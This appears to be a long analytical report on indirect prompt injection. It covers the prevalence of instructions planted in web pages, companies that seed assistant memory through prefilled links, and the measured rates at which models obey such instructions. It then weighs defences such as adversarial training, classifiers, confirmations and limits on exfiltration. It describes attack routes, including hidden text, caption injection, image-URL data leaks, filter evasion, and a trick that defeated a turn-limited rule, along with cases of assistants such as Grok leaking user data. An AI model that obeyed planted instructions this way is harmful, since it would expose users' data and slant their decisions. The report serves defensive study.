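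The search produced 27,860 matches. Many were harmless, because tutorials, news articles and source code about prompt injection contain the same phrases. Two reviewers sorted the matches, labelling near-identical ones together, and kept only text that functioned as an instruction to an AI system. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. That is about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

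The checking showed that more than two-thirds of the 999 hosts with a match had no planted instruction. Google had the same problem in its own search of Common Crawl, published in April 2026. Most matches from a simple phrase search were research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection.

Page counts can also exaggerate how many people plant instructions, because an owner who adds one line to a site's design puts it on every page. The number of hosts is a better guide. One group of near-identical commands, all asking for a story about some topic, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts.

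Site operators planted about 81% of the instructions in the Common Crawl sample. More than half of those were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but a browser doesn't display. Another 18% of all the instructions were in material that outsiders supply for a site to host, such as job adverts and marketplace listings. Only 220, or 1.8%, were in comments and similar contributions from users.

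Those 220 instructions are the closest equivalent to a YouTube comment or a Maps review. They make up only 1.8% of the instructions, but they came from 81 different hosts, more than a quarter of all the hosts affected. Planting instructions in other people's comment sections is therefore more common than the 1.8% suggests.

Khodayari and colleagues also looked up older copies of the affected pages. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. This probably overstates how long planted instructions last, because the sample included only pages that had one in October 2025, and short-lived instructions were unlikely to be caught. When the researchers revisited the pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions in the visible or hidden parts of the page body were gone.

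### What the instructions are for

To have more examples to classify, Khodayari and colleagues added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet. They queried these for injections directly, so the extra examples can't be used to estimate how common injections are. The combined set has 15,387 instructions. Some have more than one purpose, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

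| Purpose | Instructions | Share | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Protecting content or personal information | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
| Exposing AI visitors | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
| Promotion | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

Nearly all of the instructions in the first row ask for useless output, such as random numbers or one word repeated millions of times, so the row is less alarming than it looks. The researchers class these instructions as offensive, but many look more like protests. One example asks for random numbers and then states that anyone who trains an AI model on the site gives up their intellectual property.

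Some planted instructions are just pranks. According to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, one page Google found used invisible text to tell assistants to tweet like a bird. Others are meant to help readers. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* mentions instructions that make a summary remind people to check the facts themselves.

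Security researchers also plant instructions. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens with an instruction to AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not follow them. An automated search could easily count both this instruction and the examples as attacks.

Many sites ask AI systems not to crawl them, but Google found a more hostile one that tried to lure AI systems to a page that never finishes loading. Other planted instructions are meant to reveal that a visitor is an AI, usually by asking for a particular phrase in the reply. For example, an employer can put one in a job advert to catch applications written by bots.

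Attempts at theft or damage are rare and mostly crude. Besides the 13 attempts to steal data, Khodayari and colleagues found 157 instructions to run harmful commands, such as deleting files or databases. Google also found few attempts at theft, and no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Those responsible seemed mostly to be individuals running experiments or playing pranks.

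Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of the purposes Unit 42 recorded, whereas harmful commands of every kind made up about 1% of Khodayari and colleagues' set. Unit 42's figure is likely higher because it used its own company's security data, which probably contains more suspicious sites than a general archive does. One of its cases was a scam page selling "military glasses", with hidden text meant to make an AI ad checker approve the advert. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this working on a real ad checker.

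The security company Forcepoint published a smaller collection, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. It describes instructions that Forcepoint researchers found on live websites while looking for threats. Ten chosen examples are good evidence that such instructions exist, but not good evidence of how common they are.

### A 32% rise from an unknown base

Google searched for well-known injection phrases, then used Gemini to assess each match's purpose and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. Google repeated the search on several editions of the archive and found that malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

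Google didn't publish the counts behind the 32% rise. They could have risen from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. If people planted instructions independently of one another, chance could easily explain the smaller rise but almost certainly not the larger one. Even the larger rise would be less impressive if a few sites had each put the same line on hundreds of pages.

Khodayari and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how many malicious instructions Google's 32% rise might have started from. Google describes two kinds, theft and destruction. The closest categories in Khodayari and colleagues' set contain at most 170 instructions on no more than 34 hosts. If Google started from a similar number, the rise would be about 54 instructions, and a single website could account for all of them. But Google may have searched more pages, and it used different categories.

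The rise is therefore weak evidence that attackers are becoming more interested. Google also expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated because AI systems can now do more, which makes them more valuable targets, and because attackers can use AI agents to reduce their own costs. This argument is reasonable and doesn't depend on the 32% rise.

### Companies that want recommendations

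Some ordinary companies already try to influence assistants for commercial reasons. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. It found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant a favourable statement in an assistant's memory. The companies, one of them a security vendor, worked in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, law and recipes.

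The method usually relies on a "Summarize with AI" button on the company's website. The button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled message containing instructions to summarize the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this, the company may get an advantage in later conversations.

This differs from an instruction in a map listing because the user has to click, and the company's words then arrive as the user's own message. A model that perfectly separated its user's requests from retrieved content would still treat those words as a request. The better defences are to show users the whole message before the assistant receives it and to ask their permission before saving anything to memory.

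Microsoft doesn't report how often the prompts worked. It says results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours. We also don't know how many links it examined, so we can't turn the 31 companies into a rate. The search would have missed any button whose link nobody emailed.

Microsoft found that all 50 cases involved real businesses rather than hackers or scammers. Free software supplies the code for such buttons, and its promoters market it as a way to get more citations from AI systems. A company can therefore add one without knowing about prompt injection, and its marketing staff may not think of it as an attack.

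Local businesses have the same motive, and a few have planted instructions. Unit 42 found hidden instructions on a Costa Rican spa's website for AI systems to write only positive things about the spa. One of Google's examples, which Slashdot quotes, is an instruction for assistants to call a company the best estate agent in Delaware and Maryland. Khodayari and colleagues found 85 hosts with attempts to force positive reviews, though they don't say how many belonged to local businesses.

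All of this was on websites. A real restaurant would take a bigger risk by putting a command in its Maps listing, because customers could see it and Google could remove the listing. On its own website, which nobody moderates, it can hide the text. Local businesses seem more likely to plant instructions on their websites, where an assistant that follows the link from a Maps listing could read them.

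The purposes of planted instructions would probably also differ on Maps. Many website owners want AI systems to leave their sites alone, but a restaurant has little reason to turn away an assistant that might send it customers. Promotion accounts for only 10% of instructions on the web but could be one of the main purposes on Maps, where the web's most common purposes could be rare.

### What these searches miss

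Common Crawl consists mostly of static pages. Google notes that it includes blogs, forums and their comments but leaves out most social media, because it skips sites that require a login or forbid crawling. Map reviews and video comments often load only after the page opens, and captions may load only when someone plays the video, so Common Crawl is unlikely to contain much of this text.

The searches also find only the kinds of instructions they were designed to find. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions tried to replace the model's task outright, but this is partly because they searched for phrases that do that. Miggo's calendar attack on Gemini got past a detector because its wording looked harmless, and a list of known phrases would probably have missed it too.

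Khodayari and colleagues present their count as a minimum because their method can miss disguised instructions and ones in languages other than English. It can't read pictures, so it would miss a command in a restaurant's menu photo or a video frame. A site can also show one version of a page to AI systems and another to Common Crawl.

### How to search maps and videos

Defenders can reuse some of the methods from the web searches. In Khodayari and colleagues' set, 54 wording patterns covered 95% of the instructions, so a short list of patterns should catch most crude instructions. Microsoft advises security teams to search emails, Teams messages and click records for links that open an assistant and contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source".

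Hidden text is another useful sign on the web, where about 87% of the planted instructions were invisible to human readers. It would be less useful on Maps, where an attacker can't hide text through the design of the page. On YouTube, the closest equivalent is a caption that nobody speaks in the video. A search could transcribe each video's audio, compare it with the captions the owner supplied, and flag any long passage that appears only in the captions. This would have caught the Genie instructions that Rehberger added to his transcript in 2023. It would also flag some legitimate captions, such as translations and descriptions of sounds.

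A full search would have to cover every field an assistant might read, including the text in photos and video frames. A language model could then judge whether each suspicious passage belongs where it is, as Gemini did in Google's study. People would still need to check a sample of the results, including passages the model cleared, because a planted instruction can mislead the model checking it.

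Researchers would need to repeat the search, since owners can edit captions and Google may remove a listing within days. They should count accounts as well as instructions, because one spammer who posts many instructions could be mistaken for a trend.

For anyone outside Google, the hardest part would be examining enough places. Two rates from web pages illustrate this, though there is no particular reason to expect either on Maps. If planted instructions were as common on Maps as on web pages, at one in 124,000, about 2,000 of the 250 million places on Maps would contain one. A researcher would have to check a random sample of roughly 370,000 places for a 95% chance of finding any. If the rate were that of web pages with an instruction in a user's comment, about one in 9.4 million, only about 26 places would contain one, and the researcher would have to check some 28 million.

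Moltbook, a social network whose members are mostly AI agents, is smaller than YouTube and easier to search. In *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Keane examined 137,014 Moltbook posts and comments to measure what share were prompt injections. The same method would work on a sample of YouTube comments, but Moltbook's rate would be a poor estimate of YouTube's because people write for different reasons than AI agents do.

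Google already has all the text on Maps, so it could run its April method on all of it instead of a sample and publish the counts. It has promised a separate study of social media but doesn't mention Maps or YouTube in its post.

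## How often models obey planted instructions

The estimate of one altered answer a month assumed that a model obeys 1% of the planted instructions it reads. In tests from 2026, attack success rates ranged from zero to above 90%, depending on the model, what the attacker wanted it to do and the number of attempts.

### How a test works

A tester gives the model a harmless task, plants an instruction in content that a tool returns, and checks whether the model acts on it. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model acts on the instruction.

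Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, runs such tests. In their example, a user asks Gemini to summarise and sort unread emails. One email comes from the attacker and tells Gemini to forward the others to him. An automatic checker scores the attempt 1 if Gemini's output contains a function call that would send out the private information in the correct format, and 0 if it doesn't. Over *N* attempts with scores *A*₁ to *A*ₙ,

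attack success rate = (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + … + *A*ₙ) / *N*

The attacker in this test doesn't know exactly what the user has said or what private information the context contains, and neither does someone who leaves an instruction in a map listing. The attacker therefore optimises one text over many invented conversations and secrets, and the researchers measure how well it works on new ones. Shi and colleagues say they worry most about texts that work in many contexts, because an attacker could produce one with little effort and use it against many people at once.

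The measured rate depends on which actions the test counts. A test that counts only forwarded emails gives a score of 0 when the model recommends the attacker's restaurant. It also gives a 0 when a weak model tries to obey but gets the function call wrong. Shi and colleagues warn against mistaking that kind of failure for security. They tested the model alone, without the extra guardrails in Google's products.

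### One attempt and many

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a planted instruction works 1% of the time, 100 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer could truthfully report either figure for the same model.

Real attempts aren't independent, because some situations are much easier to exploit than others. An average success rate of 1% across 100 tasks could mean that the model has a 1% chance of obeying in each one. In that case, 100 attempts at each task would succeed at least once in about 63 of them. The same average could also mean that the model always obeys in one task and never in the other 99, so extra attempts would gain the attacker nothing.

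Published results fall between these extremes. The figures below for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The others come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a developer's report on its tests of a new model). Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests in attacking AI models, supplied the attacks but used a different set for Opus 4.5.

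| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

An attacker who uses public content can make most of his attempts before he publishes anything. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. That argument is convincing for a company's private agent but less so for a consumer assistant, because the attacker can open an account and test his instructions there. Rehberger needed ten attempts to write an instruction that worked on Bard, and a victim would have seen only the one that worked.

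### Results for Anthropic's models

Anthropic's card covers three settings. In two of them, coding and controlling a computer through its screen, the attacks came from Shade, an automated Gray Swan tool that learns which attacks work. For coding, Shade developed its attacks against earlier models, and Anthropic then tested the new models against the resulting attacker in the same 40 scenarios. For screen control, Shade optimised its attacks directly on the 14 test scenarios.

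The third setting, web browsing, is closer to an assistant that reads public content. Professional attackers wrote the planted instructions, and Anthropic chose 129 situations in which the model was certain to see them. These are the results with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts:

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with safeguards |
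|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% (23 of 40 scenarios) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Screen control | 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browsing | 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

Opus 5 did much better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in every setting. The coding comparison may exaggerate the improvement, because Shade practised on earlier models, which may have included Opus 4.8.

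The risk is also more uneven than the averages show. In screen control, Opus 5 obeyed planted instructions in about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%), all in the same scenario, where the attacks succeeded about 7.5% of the time.

No attack succeeded in the 129 browsing scenarios, which is impressive but doesn't rule out a rare weakness. If attackers could break 2% of all such scenarios, a sample of 129 would still include none of them about 7% of the time.

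A model that rarely obeys planted instructions in one setting may still obey them often in another. Without safeguards, Anthropic's Mythos 5 obeyed 0.45% of the time in coding and 29.7% in browsing. The tests used different attackers, which may explain some of the gap. VentureBeat reported that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, never obeyed in 200 coding attempts, but that in screen control the attack success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200.

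### Independent comparisons

Gray Swan's own test allows comparisons between companies. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes the public contest that the test grew out of. In the contest, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, trying to hijack an agent without its user noticing, and they succeeded against every model.

For the test, Gray Swan and its partners wrote 28 new scenarios and kept 1,130 attacks that worked on several models. The partners include the British and American governments' AI security institutes and several AI developers. The scenarios cover coding, screen control and other tool use, and the attackers try to cause serious harm, such as stealing data, deleting files or making unauthorised payments. The attacks don't adapt to the model under test.

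In the results Anthropic published from this test in July, attackers broke Meta's Muse Spark within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time, the lowest rate for any model not made by Anthropic. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%, hardly better than the 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Two less capable versions of GPT-5.6 had rates of 30.4% and 43.9%.

Newer figures come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which Gray Swan launched in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rates, at 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attacks, followed closely by Anthropic's models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

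Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for these public tests itself and keeps editorial control, though it also does private evaluations for AI companies. It developed 12 of the tracker's other tests with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model came last on injection, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

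An app that uses Maps may run on Gemini 3.7 Flash or an older model, so the best Gemini score doesn't necessarily apply to it. Developers often choose a cheaper model for simple jobs such as finding a restaurant, and the GPT-5.6 results suggest that this can double the attack success rate.

OpenAI has published newer figures from its own test of GPT-6 Sol. The model resisted 97.13% of indirect injections, failing about one time in 35, and 99.99% of direct ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). These results can't be ranked against Gray Swan's because the attacks are different.

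### A test with a provider's own listing

A fraudulent restaurant mainly needs the model to recommend it, which these tests don't measure. The closest experiment is in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026). The attacker in that experiment is a provider who controls only the text attached to their own product, much as a business owner controls a Maps listing.

An assistant running on GPT-5 chooses among three products for a user whose needs and preferences it can look up. The provider of one product can't see this information or change the public facts about any of the products. The provider's text tells the assistant to favour that product, relate it to what the assistant knows about the user, and offer help with the next step.

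The researchers ran 144 tasks with neutral text and again with the planted instructions, in three simulated environments and with six models playing the user. They counted a task as a success only when the simulated user explicitly chose the provider's product. The instructions raised the success rate by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in the three environments. The provider had one attempt per task and used text fixed in advance.

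Part of the difference from Gray Swan's low rates may be due to the model's age, since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. The type of request also matters, because there is good reason to refuse a stranger's request to delete files but little reason to refuse a request for a recommendation.

The size of the effect may not carry over to Maps. The users and products were invented. The provider's product was always one of the three candidates and always met the user's basic requirements, whereas an assistant might never retrieve a real listing. Real people may also be harder to persuade than models playing people.

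Results from email and coding tests are partly relevant to map listings, because in all three cases a model reads a command in a tool's output and may follow it. But a coding agent usually has more powerful tools than an assistant looking up a restaurant, and an attacker can write more in an email than in a place name. The success rates in those tests probably overstate the chance that a planted place name makes an assistant leak private data, though they may understate the chance that it slants a recommendation.

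For video, Lu and colleagues' rates of 15% to 28% on small open models are still the closest measurement. No one appears to have published a comparable test of captions or video frames on a current commercial assistant.

### Training a model to resist

Developers can make these attacks succeed less often by training the model on tasks in which a tool's output contains a planted instruction, and rewarding it for finishing the user's task without following that instruction. Google did this with Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues report that this adversarial training made Gemini harder to attack with no noticeable loss in its other abilities, although earlier research had often found that such training made models worse at ordinary work.

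The researchers don't consider training a sufficient defense on its own, because it improves resistance to known attacks and nobody can list all the possible ones. They also found that models that are better at following instructions are sometimes easier to attack, so more capable models aren't necessarily more resistant.

The training needs a supply of attacks, which people produce slowly. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learns through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI uses the attacker to find weaknesses in its models before release and train against them. OpenAI says its latest models had already reached the top of the scale on the common tests. Anthropic dropped an older Gray Swan test this year for the same reason.

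A larger set of attacks doesn't always make better training data. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes how researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH compared two automated attackers against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then trained a copy of the model on each set and tested both copies against three new attacks.

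In the worst case, the copy trained on the larger collection obeyed the planted instructions in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the copy trained on the smaller one. With only 40 tasks, chance could explain the gap, but the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. The researchers think the attackers kept rewording a few tricks that worked, so the model learned to resist those and little else. This fits Ye and colleagues' view that models resist familiar attacks largely by memorising them.

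The same researchers built a training method that rewards the attacker for finding new kinds of attack and teaches the model to check whether each action serves the user's request. After training, standard attacks worked less than 0.5% of the time on average in AgentDojo, the test environment that includes restaurant and hotel reviews. Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86%.

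### Screening content first

A content classifier is a separate model that examines retrieved text before the assistant uses it. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) explains that the company trained its classifiers on real examples, many of them from researchers who report flaws for a reward. Gemini drops any retrieved content in which the classifier finds malicious instructions and answers from the rest. If nothing is left, it blocks the response.

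Dropping suspicious content works well for a restaurant search, because the assistant can recommend another place. But when a user asks about a single video, dropping the transcript may leave nothing to summarise.

Anthropic's classifiers, which it calls probes, reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 with extended thinking from 7.03% to 2.09% in coding, but only from 7.14% to 5.11% in screen control. Opus 5's 0% attack success rate in browsing also depended on a second classifier, which checks the assistant's actions rather than what it reads.

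A classifier can also discard information the agent needs for the user's task. In the Waterloo study, an agent protected by PromptGuard, a published filter, completed the user's real task only 16.19% of the time under one attack. PromptGuard stopped slightly more attacks than the researchers' own method, but it threw out the whole email or document each time.

False alarms are a greater problem when planted instructions are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found them on one in 124,000 web pages. If they are equally common in Maps records, and a classifier wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000, it would flag about 124 harmless records for every record with a planted instruction, even if it caught every planted instruction. Leaving a few restaurants out of an answer would do Google little harm, but the restaurants' owners might object.

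### Attackers who adapt

Shi and colleagues found that many defences that did well against a fixed set of attacks failed against slightly altered ones. A fair test therefore lets the attacker see what the defence blocks and try again. For example, the Waterloo method looked nearly perfect against standard attacks, but attackers who rewrote their text around 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hardest tasks.

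Attackers have also got past the filters in commercial products, as Miggo did with its calendar invitation. *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (Arntz, 2026) describes researchers who disguised instructions so that the first security checks couldn't read them. xAI's assistant Grok then leaked the user's name, approximate location and conversation history when asked to summarise a page. The same method made Gemini produce content that it normally refuses to write. Google had improved its defences by August 2026 but hadn't fully closed the gap.

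Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did much worse against an adaptive attacker than in a fixed test. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test the agent's automatic safety checks. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this agent, and it succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

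His web page was set up so that the model caused harm by completing an ordinary request in its own way, without being told to do anything harmful. A restaurant assistant can't run programs, so we can't infer much about Maps from his success rate. But it does show that a determined attacker can do far better than 0 out of 720.

### Whether anyone can remove the weakness

The security expert Bruce Schneier has doubted for some time that better defences will solve the problem. Responding to the invitation study in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (Schneier on Security, 2025), he called prompt injection a fundamental property of current language models. He wrote that there are infinitely many possible attacks, with "no way to block them as a class", and that a solution would need new basic science.

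Falling success rates are consistent with Schneier's claim that prompt injection can't be prevented in general. His claim covers every possible attack, while success rates measure only the attacks people have tried. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), he repeated the claim and added that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

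Shi and colleagues describe an academic consensus that training alone can't fully solve prompt injection. OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

Whether a different kind of model could resist planted instructions better is an open question. A reader commenting on Schneier's July post accepted that models which take in one undifferentiated stream of tokens may always be somewhat prone to confusion, but thought other designs were possible. *ASIDE* attempts one by marking data tokens inside the model. Calling the problem impossible to solve is therefore too strong for language models in general, though it may well be right for the ones people use now.

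Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop some attacks. Rehberger's page contained no harmful command for the model to ignore, and a false review praising a restaurant's food contains none either. A model can treat both purely as data and still do what the attacker wants.

A low rate may be enough for an attacker who plants public content. If the model in the invented listing example obeyed 0.2% of the time, the single-attempt rate for Opus 5, the attacker would get one altered answer every five months instead of one a month. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.1%, he would get about three a month. He could also plant more listings, which would take little effort if Google didn't catch them.

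## Limiting what an assistant may do after reading public content

A model that obeys only one in 500 planted instructions will still obey some, and an attacker who uses public content can wait until it does. David C advised assuming this will happen and limiting the harm. Developers can do this by restricting what an assistant may do once it has read text written by strangers, whether or not anyone has noticed an attack.

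Ordinary software can enforce most of these restrictions, so persuasive wording alone won't get past them. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) prefers this approach to adding more AI. He argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is a failure by the standards of application security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. Fixed rules fail when the developer forgets to cover something.

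### Asking the user first

The most familiar restriction is requiring the user to confirm an action. If a user tells Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events, it lists the events it finds and waits for approval. After the invitation study, Google required approval for more kinds of risky operations, including those that involve Gmail or Calendar data, cross from one app to another, or control a device.

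Asking the user to confirm each action should stop instructions in a restaurant listing from making the assistant open a window, provided the user reads the question and finds it odd. Confirmation does not prevent slanted recommendations, because the assistant takes no action that anyone would think to confirm.

The user also has to understand what they are approving. According to Kaspersky, Yair's notification attack put the real request in a part of the message that the user couldn't notice or understand. A confirmation would be more reliable if ordinary software, rather than the model, worded it and named the exact action and its target.

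Confirmations take the user's time and attention, and people who see too many start approving them without reading. Willison points out that this happens to careful people too. Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing attack when he was jet-lagged.

An assistant can ask the user for approval less often if it sorts actions by risk. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, propose three tiers. Reading public data would need no confirmation. Changing the user's own files or calendar would need a quick confirmation if any of the details came from an untrusted source. Sending an email or paying money would need strict checks and stronger proof of approval. Under this scheme, the assistant could search for restaurants without interrupting the user, but it would need one tap to add the dinner to a calendar using details from the search, and stricter approval to pay a deposit.

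Nassi and colleagues suggest two less restrictive measures: a countdown with a cancel button before an action, and a button to reverse it afterwards. These suit actions like switching on a boiler, but they help much less with a leaked email because nobody can recall it.

### Closing the ways out

Gemini checks links using Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous websites, and replaces bad ones with the words "suspicious link removed". The check can miss a fraudulent restaurant's new booking page, which may have no bad record yet, and it doesn't catch false phone numbers because they aren't links. Users lose little from the check unless it removes a genuine link.

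Blocking images closes the route that Rehberger used against Bard. Microsoft stopped Bing Chat from loading images in May 2023 after he reported the same problem there, according to Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Google says Gemini doesn't display images from outside addresses. Users see fewer pictures as a result, though an assistant could still show photos that Maps hosts.

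A limit on what an assistant may do after reading public content has to cover every product and tool. SC Media describes GeminiJack, an attack on the business version of Gemini. Noma Labs, a security research group, gave the attack its name. An employee's routine search brought up a planted document, email or invitation, and private search results then leaked through an image URL. Google has since addressed the problem.

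The security company Tenable found a different kind of gap in Gemini. Tenable's *The Trifecta* lists several defences its researchers saw, including redirecting links through a Google address and cutting suspicious answers short. But Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* reports that the protections for images and links didn't apply to the tool Gemini used to browse the web. That tool could send a user's saved information and location to an attacker's server without Gemini asking for confirmation. Google has closed this gap too.

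Anthropic limits which web addresses Claude can open. Willison (2026) explains in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that Claude's tool for opening web pages accepts only an exact address that the user typed or that Claude's search tool returned. If a planted instruction tells Claude to add private data to the end of an address and open it, the tool will not open it because the address is new. The rule can also stop Claude from guessing the address of a restaurant's menu, which is a mild inconvenience. A researcher, Ayush Paul, found a loophole that the rule had left open.

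### Private data and memory

An assistant is especially dangerous when it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. Removing any one of the three prevents an attacker from stealing the data. An assistant that answers questions about restaurants has to read untrusted content, so the developer must restrict its access to private data or its ability to communicate with the outside world.

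A developer can bar the assistant from opening email, documents or the calendar once a stranger's text is in the context. Gemini had an early version of this rule, but it applied only to the turn in which the untrusted content arrived. Rehberger found that an injected instruction could get around it by telling the assistant to act in a later turn (Embrace the Red, *Google Gemini*). A stricter rule would apply until the untrusted content left the context, which in most assistants happens when the user starts a new conversation.

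Barring an assistant from private data after it reads public content would inconvenience users. Suppose a user asks for a restaurant near tomorrow's last meeting. The assistant needs the calendar to find the meeting and Maps to find the restaurant. If it reads Maps first, the rule blocks the calendar. If it reads the calendar first, the meeting details are already in its context when the Maps listings arrive, and only a restriction on outward communication would protect them. The rule also doesn't protect the conversation itself or anything the assistant already remembers about the user.

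Memory needs its own rule because a false memory can outlast the listing that created it. Nassi and colleagues propose that Gemini refuse to update its Saved Info after using any tool that brings in outside data. A fraudulent restaurant listing could then mislead Gemini in one conversation but not in later ones. The rule would also inconvenience users who found a place they liked and asked Gemini to remember it, because Gemini would have to refuse or send them to a settings page to type it in.

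This rule wouldn't stop the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found, because they work before any tool has run.

Users can set some limits themselves. Kaspersky suggests disconnecting apps that Gemini doesn't need and turning off its access to phone notifications. Someone who uses Gemini only to find restaurants and summarise videos would lose nothing by disconnecting their email. But most people will keep the default settings, so the defaults matter more.

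### Google's response and the reassessed risk

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) reports that Google now keeps its fixed rules for confirmations, links and combinations of tools in one central policy engine. When researchers report a new attack, staff can change a setting quickly without waiting to retrain a model. Google also simulates attacks on apps such as Gmail and Docs with each defence on and then off. Gavish publishes no results from these tests, and he writes that a company can't solve indirect prompt injection once and move on.

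Users can see some of these limits. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* states that Gemini may show a security warning and sometimes give no answer. One malicious email in an inbox may therefore prevent Gemini from summarizing the others.

In its statement on the invitation study, Google said it had rerun the original attacks and many variations, and that its defences held. Miggo and Yair later got past the improved defences with new methods. Their attacks don't contradict Google's statement, but they show that defences that stop old attacks and their variations may still fail against new ones.

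Nassi and colleagues made their own estimate of how far defences could reduce the risk. They assumed that Gemini had five measures in place:

- Each agent keeps its context separate from the others.
- Gemini limits chains of tool calls within a single reply.
- Simple fixed checks look for abnormal inputs and outputs, such as offensive language.
- Gemini asks for confirmation, or refuses, when an action follows the use of outside data.
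- Gemini compares what it would do with and without the outside data, and asks the user if the two differ.

They then scored an attacker who had to defeat this combination, using the same six factors as before. He would need a cluster of specialised processors (1 for equipment), advanced knowledge of AI (1 for expertise), details of how the defences work (0 for knowledge) and months of preparation (0 for time). The window of opportunity stays at 3 and user interaction at 2. The mean is

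(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 1.17

which counts as "unlikely". Six of the 14 risks fell to medium, including leaked emails, opened windows and phishing. Four fell to low and four to very low.

This was an estimate, and the researchers didn't test it by attacking a system with these defences. A small change in scoring would also alter the result, because "unlikely" ends at 1.2. One extra point on any factor would raise the mean to 1.33, or "moderately likely", and all six medium risks would become high. An extra point is plausible, since Miggo's calendar attack doesn't seem to have needed months of work on a computing cluster, though Miggo faced Google's defences rather than this exact combination.

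The researchers also gave all five classes of attack the same scores, even though some have more protection than others. For the misuse of a single agent's tools, such as deleting a meeting, the only protection in their table is the limit on chains of tool calls. It is hard to see why defeating that one measure should take as much equipment and time as defeating all five measures.

The estimate applies least well to a restaurant search. Comparing Gemini's behaviour with and without outside data works when a calendar entry makes it open a window, because Gemini wouldn't otherwise have opened one. In a restaurant search, the two answers will differ whether or not anyone has planted anything, because Gemini has no restaurants to recommend without Maps data. A check for offensive language also won't flag planted praise for the food.

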